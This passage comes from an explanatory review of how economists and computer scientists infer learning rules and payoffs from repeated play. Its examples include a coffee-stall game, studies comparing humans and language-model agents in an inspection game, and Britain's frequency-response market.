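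Wilcox finds the bias both when analysts compare the fit of separate rules and when they estimate the weight of each kind of learning in a combined model. In EWA that weight is *δ*, so a single estimate of *δ* for a varied group may be too low.

### Ways to tell them apart

Fitting each person separately avoids this bias but requires long records. Cabrales and García-Fontes found that with 30 to 50 rounds, a typical length for an experiment, individual estimates were seriously biased. When they instead assumed that each person's parameters come from a common distribution and estimated that distribution, the estimates had little or no bias even in short samples. However, they had to assume the distribution's shape, and they tried only some of the possible shapes.

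Experimenters can also collect data other than choices. In *Comparing Learning Models With Ideal Micro Experimental Data Sets*, participants played a two-action game for 60 rounds. In each round they stated what they expected their opponent to do, and a scoring rule rewarded accuracy. The analyst can then test whether people respond to their beliefs without having to guess those beliefs. In *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, Salmon also collected a different kind of data and found signs that participants changed their learning rule during the experiment, in which case even one person's data can reflect several rules.

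Before trusting an estimate, an analyst can run a *parameter-recovery test*, which means simulating players with known parameters, fitting the model to their moves and checking whether the estimates are close to the true values. This tests whether the data are informative enough, assuming the rule is right. To test whether the method can identify the right rule, the analyst has to simulate players who follow different rules and see whether it picks the correct one each time, as Salmon did.

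The choice of game can help more than the choice of statistics. The four-action game that Cason and colleagues used was well suited to distinguishing equilibrium from learning, but it is less suited to distinguishing one learning rule from another, because Hopkins's result suggests that reinforcement learning and fictitious play may lead to similar behavior in the long run.

To separate those two rules, the experimenter needs a game in which missed payoffs matter. In a *beauty contest*, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a set fraction, such as two-thirds, of the average wins a prize. Everyone else gets nothing, so under reinforcement learning most players have no reason to change. Players who follow fictitious play can work out which number would have won. In the experiments that Camerer and colleagues analysed, choices fell steadily towards zero, much faster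 than reinforcement learning predicts. On average, fictitious play gave the choices players made about 2.2 times the probability that reinforcement learning did, although both rules rarely predicted the exact number.

Experimenters can also vary what participants find out. If participants don't see what the other actions would have earned, they can't respond to missed payoffs. Erev and colleagues note that learning models differ much more clearly in tasks with limited feedback and rare but important outcomes.

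### Players who expect others to learn

Under all three rules, players react to what has happened without considering how their own moves will affect their rivals. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested rules that include such foresight on 251 people and 2,099 agents running on language models from 2024 and 2025.

In Sohail and colleagues' first experiment, each participant played an employee who chose to work or shirk for 150 rounds, while a computer program played an employer who chose whether to inspect. They compared reinforcement learning, fictitious play, a fixed mixed strategy with no learning, and *influence play*. An influence player realises, for example, that working in this round may make the employer less likely to inspect in the next.

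Influence play fitted the human choices best, but not by much. Over about 10,000 choices, it assigned an average probability of about 54.4% to the moves people made, compared with 54.1% for the fixed strategy. Simulation provides better evidence, because when the fitted rule generated whole games by itself, it chose to work in 35% of rounds and changed its choice in 48%, close to the human figures of 34% and 46%.

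The same check showed that fitted rules did not reproduce how some language models played. Reinforcement learning was the best-fitting rule for DeepSeek, which worked in 1% of rounds, but simulated players following the fitted rule worked in 66%. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 5% and 59%. When the fitted rule predicts one move at a time, it starts from the agent's real history, so it can do well by predicting that the agent will keep doing what it has been doing. In a full simulation, the history consists of moves the rule itself generated, so its errors accumulate.

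When Sohail and colleagues told the models to predict the employer's move before choosing, fictitious play became the best-fitting rule for DeepSeek and influence play for GPT-4.1, and simulations came much closer to the models' real behaviour. Influence play fitted GPT-5 best even without this instruction. Simulations matched how often GPT-5 chose to work, but not how often it changed its choice (53% in reality, 43% in the simulations).

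These estimates describe a model together with its prompt. For instance, the agents saw only the last ten rounds, so the experimenters partly determined how much of the past the agents could use.

In a second experiment, participants played rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned to different depths. EWA and its self-tuning version were among the candidate rules, but neither ranked first in any group. In the rule that described people best, players keep revising their estimate of how deeply the opponent reasons. A different model of reasoning about opponents ranked first for GPT-5, which earned more than the human participants did. The rule that ranked first for people fitted GPT-5's choices equally well, and ranked lower only because of a penalty for complexity. Parameter-recovery tests gave good to excellent results for the top-ranked rules, but as before, such tests can't show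 that another rule didn't produce the data.

### Recovering the equations of motion

In *Discovering How Agents Learn Using Few Data*, Sakos, Varvitsiotis and Piliouras (2023) treat the speed at which each player's probabilities change as an unknown polynomial in everyone's current probabilities. They estimate the polynomial's coefficients instead of choosing from a list of rules. To manage with few observations, they use constraints that any sensible learning process should satisfy.

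Matching pennies shows how much constraints can help. Let *x* and *y* be the probabilities that Alice and Bob show heads, and suppose the analyst assumes only that the speed of *x* is a polynomial of degree three or less in *x* and *y*. It has ten unknown coefficients, so the analyst needs at least ten observations. If an action that Alice never plays stays unplayed, the speed must be zero when *x* is 0 or 1. The polynomial then has to take the form

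$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)(a+bx+cy)$$

which leaves three unknowns. If Alice also always moves towards the action that currently earns more, and the analyst knows her payoffs, then *x* must rise when *y* is above ¼ and fall when it is below. This is possible only if *b* is 0 and *a* is −*c*/4. The single remaining unknown, *c*, sets the speed of learning, and one accurate observation away from *y* = ¼ would determine it.

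In simulations, Sakos and colleagues accurately recovered several kinds of learning dynamics from five observations of one short trajectory, and could forecast even chaotic paths for some time. But they observed the players' probabilities, while an analyst of human play usually sees only the moves. Estimating a probability near 50% to within 2 percentage points takes about 2,400 moves, during which the player may keep learning. The method is therefore better suited to algorithms whose probabilities the analyst can read directly, or to large populations. It also requires its constraints to be true. If Alice sometimes moved away from the better action, perhaps to influence Bob, the method would still return an equation in which she never does.

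If the payoffs were also unknown, the analyst would face the same kind of ambiguity as with noisy players, because doubling Alice's payoffs and halving her learning speed would produce the same path.

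## How are payoffs recovered through a learning rule?

To infer unknown payoffs, an analyst can assume a learning rule and look for payoffs under which it would have produced the players' moves. Computer scientists first developed this approach for single learners, as part of inverse reinforcement learning. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) recounts that Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 1998 by asking whether one could work out an agent's rewards "by observation during, rather than after, learning". But most later methods assumed that the agent had finished learning.

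### What a settled player doesn't show

Suppose Carol, the shoe seller, has chosen one of two adverts and now shows it every day. The analyst can tell that she thinks it is the better one, but the other could be slightly worse or useless. The way she reached her choice reveals more. Suppose she first showed both adverts equally often and dropped one as soon as its average return fell behind by

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}$$

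where *T* is the total number of showings she plans and *n* is how often she has shown each advert so far. This is a standard rule called *successive elimination*, for returns between 0 and 1. If she plans 10,000 showings and drops an advert after showing it 1,000 times, it was about 0.27 worse. If she drops it after 4,000, it was only about 0.14 worse. An analyst who knows her rule can work this out without seeing a single sale.

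Guo and colleagues prove that no method can make the error shrink faster than 1/√*n*, where *n* is now the average number of times the learner tries the inferior action. Good learners soon give up on bad actions, so they leave less evidence of how bad those actions were.

Some learners' moves reveal almost nothing about their payoffs. If Carol shows the adverts at random for a trial period of fixed length and then sticks with the winner, she can have low regret, but her moves reveal only which advert won. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove that an observer who assumes only that the learner has low regret can't be guaranteed to learn more than this. If Carol always shows the first advert, she has no regret whether the second is equally good or worthless. Any estimate of the second advert's return must be badly wrong in one of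 these cases, however long the record.

A better result holds for learners whose choices are noisy, with probabilities that depend on payoffs through the logit formula. If the analyst knows the noise level and the learner's own estimates improve quickly enough, the analyst can eventually recover all the payoff differences from the frequencies of the learner's choices. But this method ignores the order of the choices. The information comes from the noise, and learning only adds an error that fades with time.

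### Inferring rewards from single steps

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, infer rewards from how an agent's strategy changes as it learns. They study agents who move through a series of situations, and assume that each new strategy is a noisy best response to what the agent could expect under its previous one. They prove that two successive strategies are enough to infer the rewards, up to adjustments that don't change which strategy is best. In a small simulated maze, the learner's two strategies scored −19.7 and 0.72. An observer who inferred the rewards from those strategies and worked out the best strategy for those rewards scored 5.68, the highest possible.

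In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) instead assume that the learner takes small steps in whichever direction raises its expected reward. Each step is a learning rate multiplied by the slope of expected reward. That slope is linear in the unknown rewards, so the analyst can estimate them by least squares. They argue that a learner's mistakes are useful evidence. For example, someone watching a driver learn a new circuit sees what happens in dangerous positions that an expert would never get into.

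For example, suppose Alice opens her coffee stall with probability ½ and opening earns her *d* more than staying home. The slope of her expected payoff with respect to her log-odds of opening is ½ × ½ × *d*, or *d*/4. If her log-odds rise by 1 in one step, *d* is 4 if her learning rate is 1 and 8 if it is ½. When the rates are unknown, Ramponi and colleagues estimate them together with the rewards, which leaves the overall size of the rewards undetermined. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) avoids this ambiguity by assuming that the analyst knows the rate. In the two-firm market, the known price formula resolved the ambiguity.

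### From a candidate payoff to a likelihood

An and Du extend this approach to many players learning at once. They want to recover the whole rule that turns everyone's actions into a payoff for each player, such as an advertising platform's secret system of rankings and rebates. Their method, DIML, can represent the unknown rule as a neural network, so the analyst doesn't have to guess its form. In the coffee game, only the cost *c* is unknown, so the calculation can be done by hand.

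In DIML's learning rule, a player's score for each action, $Q(a)$, moves towards what that action would have earned against the rivals' moves $b_t$ on day *t*:

$$Q_{t+1}(a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_t(a)+\alpha\,u(a,b_t)$$

The next choice then has probabilities

$$P_{t+1}(a)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{\beta Q_{t+1}(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_{t+1}(a')}}+\frac{\varepsilon}{k}$$

Here *α* is the speed of learning, *β* is the player's sensitivity to the scores (a higher *β* means less noise), *ε* is the share of choices made completely at random, and *k* is the number of actions.

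Suppose again that both sellers open on day 1, both stay home on day 2 and Alice opens on day 3. Let *α* and *β* be ½, *ε* be 0 and all scores start at 0. Alice's score for staying home is always 0, and the table follows her score for opening under three guesses about the cost:

| | *c* = 4 | *c* = 6 | *c* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from opening on day 1 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Score for opening after day 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
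| Chance of staying home on day 2 | 50% | 62% | 73% |
| What opening would have earned on day 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Score for opening after day 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Chance of opening on day 3 | 82% | 68% | 50% |
| Likelihood of both choices | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The likelihood is highest at a cost of about 5.4, but two choices are far too few to rule out 4 or 8.

At the true cost of 6, most of Alice's change of mind comes from the 4 she missed by staying home on day 2, so the rule assumes she knew how much she had missed. An and Du allow other learning rules, provided that players respond to the payoffs of actions they didn't take. Reinforcement learners don't, so they would need a different calculation.

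With a neural network, the analyst can't try every possible payoff rule, so DIML improves its guess step by step. In the coffee game, raising the guessed cost by 0.1 lowers the score after day 1 by 0.05 and the score after day 2 by 0.075. Of that 0.075, 0.05 comes from day 2's payoff and 0.025 carries over from day 1. If the guessed cost starts at 6, raising it would make Alice's choice on day 2 more likely and her choice on day 3 less likely. The second effect is larger, so DIML lowers the guess. For a network with thousands of adjustable numbers, a computer does the same calculation for all of them at once, working backwards through the whole record.

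For every round, the computer has to evaluate each action of each player while holding the other players' moves fixed. With 300 players and ten actions each, this takes 3,000 evaluations, whereas a table of payoffs for every combination of moves would need 10³⁰⁰ rows.

### What the choices identify

An and Du prove that payoff differences are identified for a simpler player with no memory, who responds to the rivals' current moves *b* by choosing each action *a* with a probability $p(a\mid b)$ proportional to $e^{\beta u(a,b)}$. Dividing one action's probability by another's and taking logarithms gives

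$$u(a,b)-u(a',b)=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{p(a\mid b)}{p(a'\mid b)}$$

With unlimited data, we would know the probabilities on the right-hand side. If we also knew *β*, we could calculate every payoff difference, but not the level of the payoffs.

If *β* is unknown, the probabilities determine only *β* times each difference, so the differences are identified only up to scale, as they were for noisy players at equilibrium. Suppose Alice opens on 88% of days when Bob is away and 27% when he is there. Her log-odds are 2 and −1. If *β* is ½, opening earns her 4 when Bob is away and loses her 2 when he is there. If *β* is 1, it earns her 2 or loses her 1. An analyst who knows the revenues can work out *β*. Bob's presence costs Alice 6 and lowers her log-odds by 3, so *β* must be ½.

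The same algebra works for a player with scores and no random choices, if the analyst knows the speed of learning and the player's probabilities on every day. Let $d_t$ be the day's log-odds divided by *β*, which is the difference between the two scores. Rearranging the formula for the scores gives

$$u(a,b_t)-u(a',b_t)=\frac{d_{t+1}-(1-\alpha)\,d_t}{\alpha}$$

At the true cost of 6, Alice's score difference goes from −1 to 1.5 after day 2, which correctly implies that opening would have earned (1.5 + 0.5)/0.5 = 4 that day. But the analyst sees only one choice a day, not its probability, and so has to combine many days using the likelihood. An and Du also prove that the estimates converge to the truth as data accumulate, but again only for players without memory.

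Payoffs become harder to infer as play settles on one action. With *β* at ½, the difference between opening on 50% and 51% of days corresponds to a payoff difference of 0.08. The difference between 98% and 99% corresponds to 1.4, so a small error in a probability near 0 or 1 causes a large error in the inferred payoff. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, show that the same problem affects a family of noisy learners. They therefore use only rounds in which the learner was still seriously considering more than one action. They also estimate what the learner believes each action earns, since someone who is still learning acts on beliefs that may be wrong.

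### Tests on simulated players

An and Du tested DIML on simulated players who followed the learning rule it assumes. In one experiment, four players had five actions each and received payoffs from a neural network with random settings. In two others, three players had seven actions each and faced either a congestion charge or a subsidy for contributing to a public good. The largest games had 40 to 300 players and 10 to 40 actions, and each player's payoff depended only on their own action and how many players chose each action.

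In the four-player game, DIML recovered payoff differences more accurately than a method that estimated a separate payoff for every combination of moves. That method had to estimate 2,500 numbers (625 combinations for each of four players) and could not use data about one combination to estimate the payoffs for another. DIML probably also benefited because the true payoffs came from a neural network. In the three-player games, a method that was given the correct form of the payoff rule had almost no error, and DIML came close without being given it.

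DIML's errors in payoff differences stayed very small even with 300 players, but its predictions of play got worse as the number of players grew. An and Du attribute this to the growing complexity of the behaviour to be predicted. They measured the payoff errors in situations like those the players had encountered, but a new policy could create situations that are not in the record.

An and Du tested counterfactual prediction by changing how the players learned, for example by making them noisier, and comparing simulated play under the true and the estimated payoffs. They didn't change the payoff rule, which is what a city would do by introducing a fee.

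These experiments show that an analyst who knows the players' learning rule can recover their payoffs. They don't directly test An and Du's claim that learning-based methods have an advantage over equilibrium methods, because every method they compared assumes the same kind of learning. A direct test would apply an equilibrium method to the same records, with and without the early rounds.

### When the assumed rule is wrong

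An and Du also ran DIML with incorrect settings for the learning rule, such as the wrong *β*. Its predictions of play were then very inaccurate in the games with three or four players, and in the four-player game its errors grew as the fitting continued.

The coffee game shows how a wrong *β* can lead to wrong predictions even if the model fits the record perfectly. Suppose the analyst doesn't know the revenues and assumes that *β* is 1 when it is really ½. The analyst infers that opening earns Alice 2 when Bob is away, instead of 4, and correctly reproduces her opening rate of 88%. If the city then charges her 2 to open, the analyst predicts that she will open on 50% of the days when Bob is away, but she will really open on 73%.

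A wrong learning speed is sometimes easier to detect. If the analyst assumes that Alice's scores depend only on the previous day (*α* = 1), the scores of −1 and 1.5 imply a cost of 5 on day 1 and 8.5 on day 2. The cost should be the same on both days, so the analyst can tell that something is wrong.

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied a related problem, in which a robot helps people who are still learning what they like. A simulated person repeatedly suggests one of four options. The robot sees the suggestion but not the rewards, and chooses which option to try. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the number of rewards over 50 rounds, depending on what it assumed about the person:

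| How the person really chooses | Correct rule | Best wrong learning rule | Worst wrong learning rule | Assumes the person already knows their preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually the best option so far | +2.13 | −0.11 | −2.20 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a reward, switches otherwise | +3.75 | +0.94 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| In proportion to the chance that each option is best | +0.60 | +0.66 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
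| Favours options that might turn out well, with noise | +2.43 | +2.51 | −1.19 | +1.28 |

Ignoring learning made three of the four people worse off than having no help. Assuming the wrong learning rule was sometimes even worse than ignoring learning, and sometimes slightly better than assuming the right rule.

The robot helped most when the person switched options after every failure. This is a poor way to choose, but the robot can tell from each suggestion whether the last option succeeded. *Human irrationality* (2021) similarly finds that some irrational behaviour reveals more about people's rewards than rational behaviour does, if the analyst models it correctly.

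Jacq and colleagues found that wrong assumptions did less harm. In further tests in the maze, their observer assumed the wrong noise level and, for most learners, the wrong learning rule. One learner improved in random jumps and reached an average score of 1.76, while the observer scored 3.95. Another learner used the common Q-learning rule and scored 3.99, while the observer scored 3.65, a small gap compared with the variation between runs. These scores depend on finding a good strategy in the same maze, which requires less accurate rewards than predicting the effect of a fee. The method also starts from rewards that make the last observed strategy look good, so some of its success may come from imitation.

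Petriconi and colleagues also report only moderate errors when the assumed rule was somewhat wrong. But they counted only rounds in which the learner's choice and its most frequent choice overall each had a probability of at least 40%. They gave their method the exact probabilities and excluded runs in which the assumed rule was too far from the real one.

### Learning without the order of play

An analyst can also assume a learning rule but fit it only to long-run frequencies. *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) does this for players who make a noisy best response to the rival's last action. If both sellers in the coffee game follow this rule with *β* at ½, each opens on 27% of days after the rival opened and 88% of days after the rival stayed home, so in the long run each opens on about 55% of days. The estimator searches for payoffs and noise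 levels that match such long-run frequencies.

Using only the opening rate ignores useful information in the order of play. An opening rate of 55% fits both a cost of 6 with *β* at ½ and a cost of 5.5 with *β* at 1. The order of play would distinguish the two, because in the second case the sellers would open on 18% of days after the rival opened and 99% of days after the rival stayed home.

The model also implies that, in the long run, the two sellers' choices in any one round are independent. Alice's choice today depends on Bob's choice yesterday, which depended on Alice's the day before, and so on. Bob's choice today depends on a separate chain. The model therefore can't reproduce a record in which the sellers take turns.

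Aguirre Salazar and colleagues compared this estimator with one that assumes a correlated equilibrium. In their traffic game, two drivers approach a crossing and each decides whether to go or wait. Each driver's payoffs depend on eight weights, for things such as the risk of a collision. The researchers drew the drivers' choices from a correlated equilibrium of a game with known weights:

| Method | Average error, 500 observations | Average error, 2,000 observations |
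|---|---|---|
| Correlated equilibrium, new estimator | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| Noisy best response | 0.041 | 0.043 |
| Correlated equilibrium, older method | 0.111 | 0.111 |

The true weights add up to 1 for each driver, so guessing zero for all of them would give an error of 0.125. The older method did barely better than that, even though its equilibrium assumption was correct. The learning model did much better than the older method, but had more than twice the error of the new equilibrium estimator. Extra data didn't reduce the learning model's error, as expected, since it can't represent coordinated choices. The comparison favours the new equilibrium estimator because the data came from the kind of equilibrium it assumes.

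In another test, the drivers acted without any coordination, and the learning model predicted 72.6% of their actions correctly. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues say that the equilibrium methods no longer matched behaviour well, but give no accuracy figures for them. They fitted the new equilibrium estimator to these data, and it put all its weight on the mixed Nash equilibrium, in which the drivers also choose independently. The 72.6% measures how well the learning model predicted actions, so it doesn't show whether the estimated payoffs were right.

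## What happened in markets where firms were seen learning?

An and Du chose the rule by which their simulated players learned, which nobody does for real firms. The advertisers on Bing and the phone sellers on Swappa had also had an unknown amount of practice before researchers studied them. In a newly opened market, every firm starts without experience on a known date. Britain's market for frequency response opened on 1 November 2005, and Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes (2017), in *Just starting out*, followed it for six years.

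### Britain's frequency-response market

The British grid runs at 50 hertz. Its frequency falls when demand for electricity exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. National Grid, the company that runs the network, must keep the frequency within 1% of 50 hertz, so it pays some power stations to let it adjust their output at short notice, a service called *frequency response*. Before the reform, generators had to provide it at a fixed price of about £1.70 per megawatt-hour (MWh). Afterwards, firms set their own price for each generating unit once a month.

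National Grid had opposed the change. It had to buy a set amount whatever the price, and it warned that firms would take advantage of this. The regulator went ahead anyway, and the price doubled within a year.

Twenty-nine firms took part, and the ten largest earned more than 80% of the revenue. The firms knew their costs from years of providing the service, but they didn't know how rivals would bid or how much business they would lose by raising their own bids. National Grid considered more than price when choosing units, since some respond more precisely than others or happen to be running at a more convenient level. But it published everyone's bids and sales, so firms could learn from them.

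| Phase | Average price per MWh | Units with a new bid each month | Typical size of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (November 2005 to February 2007) | Rose from £3.10 to £7.20 | 40% | £1 to £3 |
| Middle (March 2007 to May 2009) | Fell to £4.80 | 30% | About £1 |
| Late (June 2009 to October 2011) | Between £4.30 and £5.10 | 30% | About £0.50 |

Firms bid very differently in the early phase. The Barking and Seabank power stations at first bid so high that they priced themselves out of the market, while others started low and gradually raised their bids. Some firms submitted different bids for similar units, probably as an experiment. Drax, which became the biggest earner, hired a trader for this market in 2006, and its revenue there more than tripled within a year. Its head of energy management recalled that "to some extent it was guess work".

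The price began to fall when Seabank and Barking cut their bids and took business from Drax, which then cut its own. At the end of 2007 Drax raised its bid for exactly two months, long enough for rivals to notice and raise theirs. None did, so Drax cut its bid again. During this phase the high bidders lowered their bids towards those of the low bidders, and the market stabilized about three and a half years after it opened.

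Doraszelski and colleagues attribute these swings to learning because demand, fuel prices and the set of active stations were fairly stable until the middle of 2009. These conditions changed more in the late phase, when bids moved least. The departure of poor bidders does not explain why bids converged, since stations that were active throughout supplied about 95% of the service for most of the period. Departures are a plausible explanation in other markets. Aguirregabiria and Jeon describe a study by Goldfarb and Xiao (2011) of firms entering local US telephone markets after deregulation. Managers anticipated their rivals better in 2002 than in 1998, apparently because many of the less able managers had failed in between.

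### Inferring costs from the settled phase

To work out what firms would have earned from other bids, Doraszelski and colleagues needed to know demand and costs. They estimated demand from all six years and found that a 1% higher bid reduced a unit's sales by about 1.6%. They inferred costs from the late phase alone, assuming that firms made no systematic mistakes about how their bids affected profit. This assumption is weaker than Nash equilibrium because it allows a firm to bid too high in one month and too low in another, as long as the errors average out.

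For a firm with a share *S* of the market that bids the same amount *b* for all its units, the condition simplifies to

$$c=b\left(1-\frac{1}{1.614\,(1-S)}\right)$$

where *c* is its cost and 1.614 is the estimated price sensitivity. A firm with 20% of the market and a bid of £5 would have a cost of £1.13. The actual estimates averaged £1.40, which is plausible given that the old fixed price of about £1.70 presumably included some profit.

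An analyst who applied this formula from the first month would have badly misjudged costs. With the firm's share held at 20%, the average price implies a cost of £0.70 at the start, £1.62 at the peak and £1.08 at the end of the middle phase. These estimates would suggest that costs more than doubled and then fell by a third, although the main cost is wear and tear on the machines, which should be fairly stable.

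Judged against the estimated costs, firms' bids were too low on average at first and too high in the middle phase. Firms also got better at correcting their errors. A bid's error here is measured by how much a slightly different bid would have raised profit. When a firm changed a bid in the early phase, about 39% of the previous month's error carried over. That share fell to 13% in the middle phase and to 3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the late phase.

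### Two kinds of belief

Firms had to form beliefs about rivals and about demand, and Doraszelski and colleagues modelled the two separately.

They modeled a firm's beliefs about its rivals' bids with weighted fictitious play, in which each past month's bids get *δ* times the weight of bids from the month after. If *δ* is 0, the firm expects rivals to repeat last month's bids, and if *δ* is 1, it gives every past month the same weight. The model keeps each month's bids together, so the firm considers only combinations of rivals' bids that have occurred.

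In the model, firms learn about demand through *adaptive learning*, an idea from macroeconomics in which people estimate unknown quantities from the data so far, as a statistician would. Each month, firms rerun the demand regression on the figures published up to then. In the simplest version, they are unsure only about National Grid's price sensitivity. Small errors in this estimate can change bids substantially. If the firm with 20% of the market underestimates the price sensitivity by 2%, its best bid rises by about 7.5%.

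In the equilibrium model used for comparison, every firm best-responds to its rivals' current bids. The table gives the average error in the predicted market price, in pounds per MWh. The forecasts labelled "one month ahead" use actual bids up to the previous month. Those labelled "run forward" use the model's own earlier predictions instead:

| What firms respond to, and what they know about demand | Middle phase, one month ahead | Middle phase, run forward | Late phase, one month ahead | Late phase, run forward |
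|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last month's bids, learning price sensitivity | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Last month's bids, demand known | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| All past bids equally, learning price sensitivity | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Nash equilibrium, learning price sensitivity | 0.42 | – | 0.17 | – |
| Nash equilibrium, demand known | 0.53 | – | 0.17 | – |

In the middle phase, the best learning models had about half the error of the standard equilibrium model. Pakes (2018) explains in *Firm Learning and Market Equilibrium* that only changes in costs or demand can move the equilibrium price, and these were small, so the equilibrium forecast dropped almost immediately to the price the learning models eventually reached. The actual price took more than two years to get there. Even when the learning model ran forward on its own predictions, it stayed closer to the actual price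 than the equilibrium forecast did.

In the late phase, equilibrium did about as well as the best learning models, partly because Doraszelski and colleagues chose the costs to fit that phase, as they acknowledge. Still, some conditions changed during those years, and the equilibrium predictions tracked those changes. The learning model that had done so well in the middle phase was less accurate when run forward through the late phase, with an error of 0.27.

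The advantage of learning models in the middle phase is real but narrower than the headline figures suggest. They predicted the overall price much better, but not the individual bids. A typical error for a single bid was about £1.10 with the best learning models and £1.20 with equilibrium. What the analyst assumed about demand also mattered more than the choice between learning and equilibrium. Given the same assumption about demand, learning about rivals beat equilibrium in 14 of 15 comparisons. But if firms also had to estimate monthly shifts in demand, the learning models' errors were between 0.67 and 1.30, all worse than for an equilibrium model in which firms knew demand. (Doraszelski and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because they had to guess how firms would project the shifts forward.)

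These forecasts also relied on hindsight, because they used costs inferred from data from 2009 to 2011. A regulator could not have made them in March 2007. An analyst whose data stopped before the market settled could have fitted a learning model, but would have needed another source for the costs.

Neither approach explains the early phase. Doraszelski and colleagues did not fit their models to it, because firms were experimenting and differed too much from one another. Their models assume that a firm chooses each bid for that month's profit alone, which rules out bidding to learn. So there is no tested model of the months that would have interested the regulator most, when the price more than doubled.

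The model fitted best when firms had short memories, with *δ* at 0.3. That value gives bids from three months ago 9% of the weight of last month's, though anything from 0 to 0.6 fitted almost as well. Firms in other markets seem to remember for longer. Aguirregabiria and Jeon describe a 2017 study by Jeon of container shipping, in which firms gave ten-year-old information about demand 45% as much weight as the latest information. A rival can change its bid next month, so old bids go out of date faster than old evidence about demand for shipping.

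### Why it took so long

Firms had little to gain from bidding better. Pakes reports that their profits averaged only 3.5% less than they would have been with full knowledge of demand and rivals' bids, even though most of the ten largest firms' bids were about 15% to 20% away from the best ones. RWE, which owned 23 units, changed its bids in only 15 of 72 months. It lost about £768,000 over those six years as a result, which might not have been enough to pay someone to watch the market full time.

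The same flatness makes it harder to infer costs from bids. With a price sensitivity of 1.614, a small firm whose cost is £1.40 maximizes its profit by bidding £3.68. If it bids 20% more, it loses only 1.4% of that profit, but an analyst who assumes the higher bid is a best response will overestimate the firm's cost by 20%. Inferred costs can therefore be far off even when regret is low in money terms.

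The mistakes hardly affected how efficiently the industry supplied the service. Doraszelski and colleagues estimate that supplying it cost the large firms £1.318 per MWh on average, compared with £1.313 had they been in equilibrium. The high prices mostly moved money from National Grid to the generators. Collusion doesn't seem to have caused the high prices, since firms' bid changes showed no overall correlation with each other, and the collusive arrangements the researchers tested would imply negative costs.

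New markets may commonly take a few years to settle. Doraszelski and colleagues cite Joskow, Schmalensee and Bailey (1998), who judged that the US market in pollution permits had become reasonably efficient within four years. But a market can also settle into a less competitive outcome. Sweeting (2007) found evidence of tacit collusion between the two largest generators in the main electricity market of England and Wales in the late 1990s.

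### Separating beliefs from payoffs

In the frequency-response market, analysts could infer costs from a settled phase. Without such a phase, an analyst has to infer both payoffs and possibly mistaken beliefs from the same choices. Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, show that this is possible with an *exclusion restriction*. The analyst needs a variable that affects the rival's payoffs but affects the firm's own payoffs only through what the rival does. If the firm responds to that variable, the firm must expect the rival to respond to it too. Aguirregabiria suggests, for example, the rival's input prices or whether the rival already operates in the market.

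Bob's nephew in the coffee game, whose free help lowers only Bob's costs, is another example. Suppose that he works for Bob full time in some months, part time in others and not at all in the rest. Alice's log-odds of opening are $(10-6B-c)/\lambda$, where *B* is now the probability with which she *expects* Bob to open. With *c* = 6 and *λ* = 2:

| Nephew's help | Bob opens | Alice expects | Alice's log-odds of opening |
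|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 0.8 |
| Part time | 60% | 60% | 0.2 |
| Full time | 80% | 60% | 0.2 |

The analyst can test whether Alice's beliefs about Bob are correct without observing them. Bob's opening rate rises by 20 percentage points with part-time help and by 40 with full-time help. If Alice's beliefs were correct, her log-odds of opening would fall twice as far with full-time help as with part-time help, whatever her payoffs were. They fall by the same amount in both cases, so at least one of her beliefs is wrong.

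To find out which one, the analyst has to know that her beliefs are right in two of the three situations. Suppose they are right when the nephew helps part time or not at all. Between those two situations, her log-odds fall by 0.6 as Bob's opening rate rises by 20 points. If the analyst knows that *λ* is 2, this means Bob's presence lowers her payoff by 6, so she must expect him on 60% of days when the nephew works full time. An analyst who instead assumed that her beliefs were correct in all three situations, and fitted a straight line through the three points, would conclude that Bob's presence lowers her payoff by only 3.

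The test can't detect every mistake. If Alice always expected Bob to open 10 percentage points more often than he does, she would still pass, because her log-odds would change in the right proportions. The analyst would correctly estimate what Bob's presence costs her, but would put the cost of opening at 6.6 instead of 6. With the exclusion restriction alone, the analyst can determine how her beliefs vary with the nephew's help only up to a scale and a starting point, so the analyst also needs two situations in which her beliefs are known.

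### Burger King's mistake

Aguirregabiria and Magesan used this method to find that Burger King underestimated McDonald's expansion in Britain in the early 1990s. McDonald's had been in the country since 1974 and Burger King only since 1988. McDonald's openings responded to the number of Burger King restaurants in a district, but Burger King's openings hardly responded to the number of McDonald's restaurants. This would be hard to explain if both chains had correct beliefs and were competing for the same customers.

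The exclusion restriction is that a rival's restaurants from the year before don't directly affect a firm's profit this year. They matter to the rival because a chain with restaurants in or near a district can open another there more cheaply. To treat some beliefs as known, Aguirregabiria and Magesan assume that each chain correctly predicts its rival in districts close to the rival's existing restaurants. They leave beliefs unrestricted in districts farther away.

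The test rejected the hypothesis that beliefs were correct for Burger King but not for McDonald's. When Aguirregabiria and Magesan imposed correct beliefs on both chains, the estimated effect of competition shrank substantially, as it did for Alice. They also allowed for the alternative explanations that some districts were attractive in ways the data didn't record, or that one chain drew in customers for the other.

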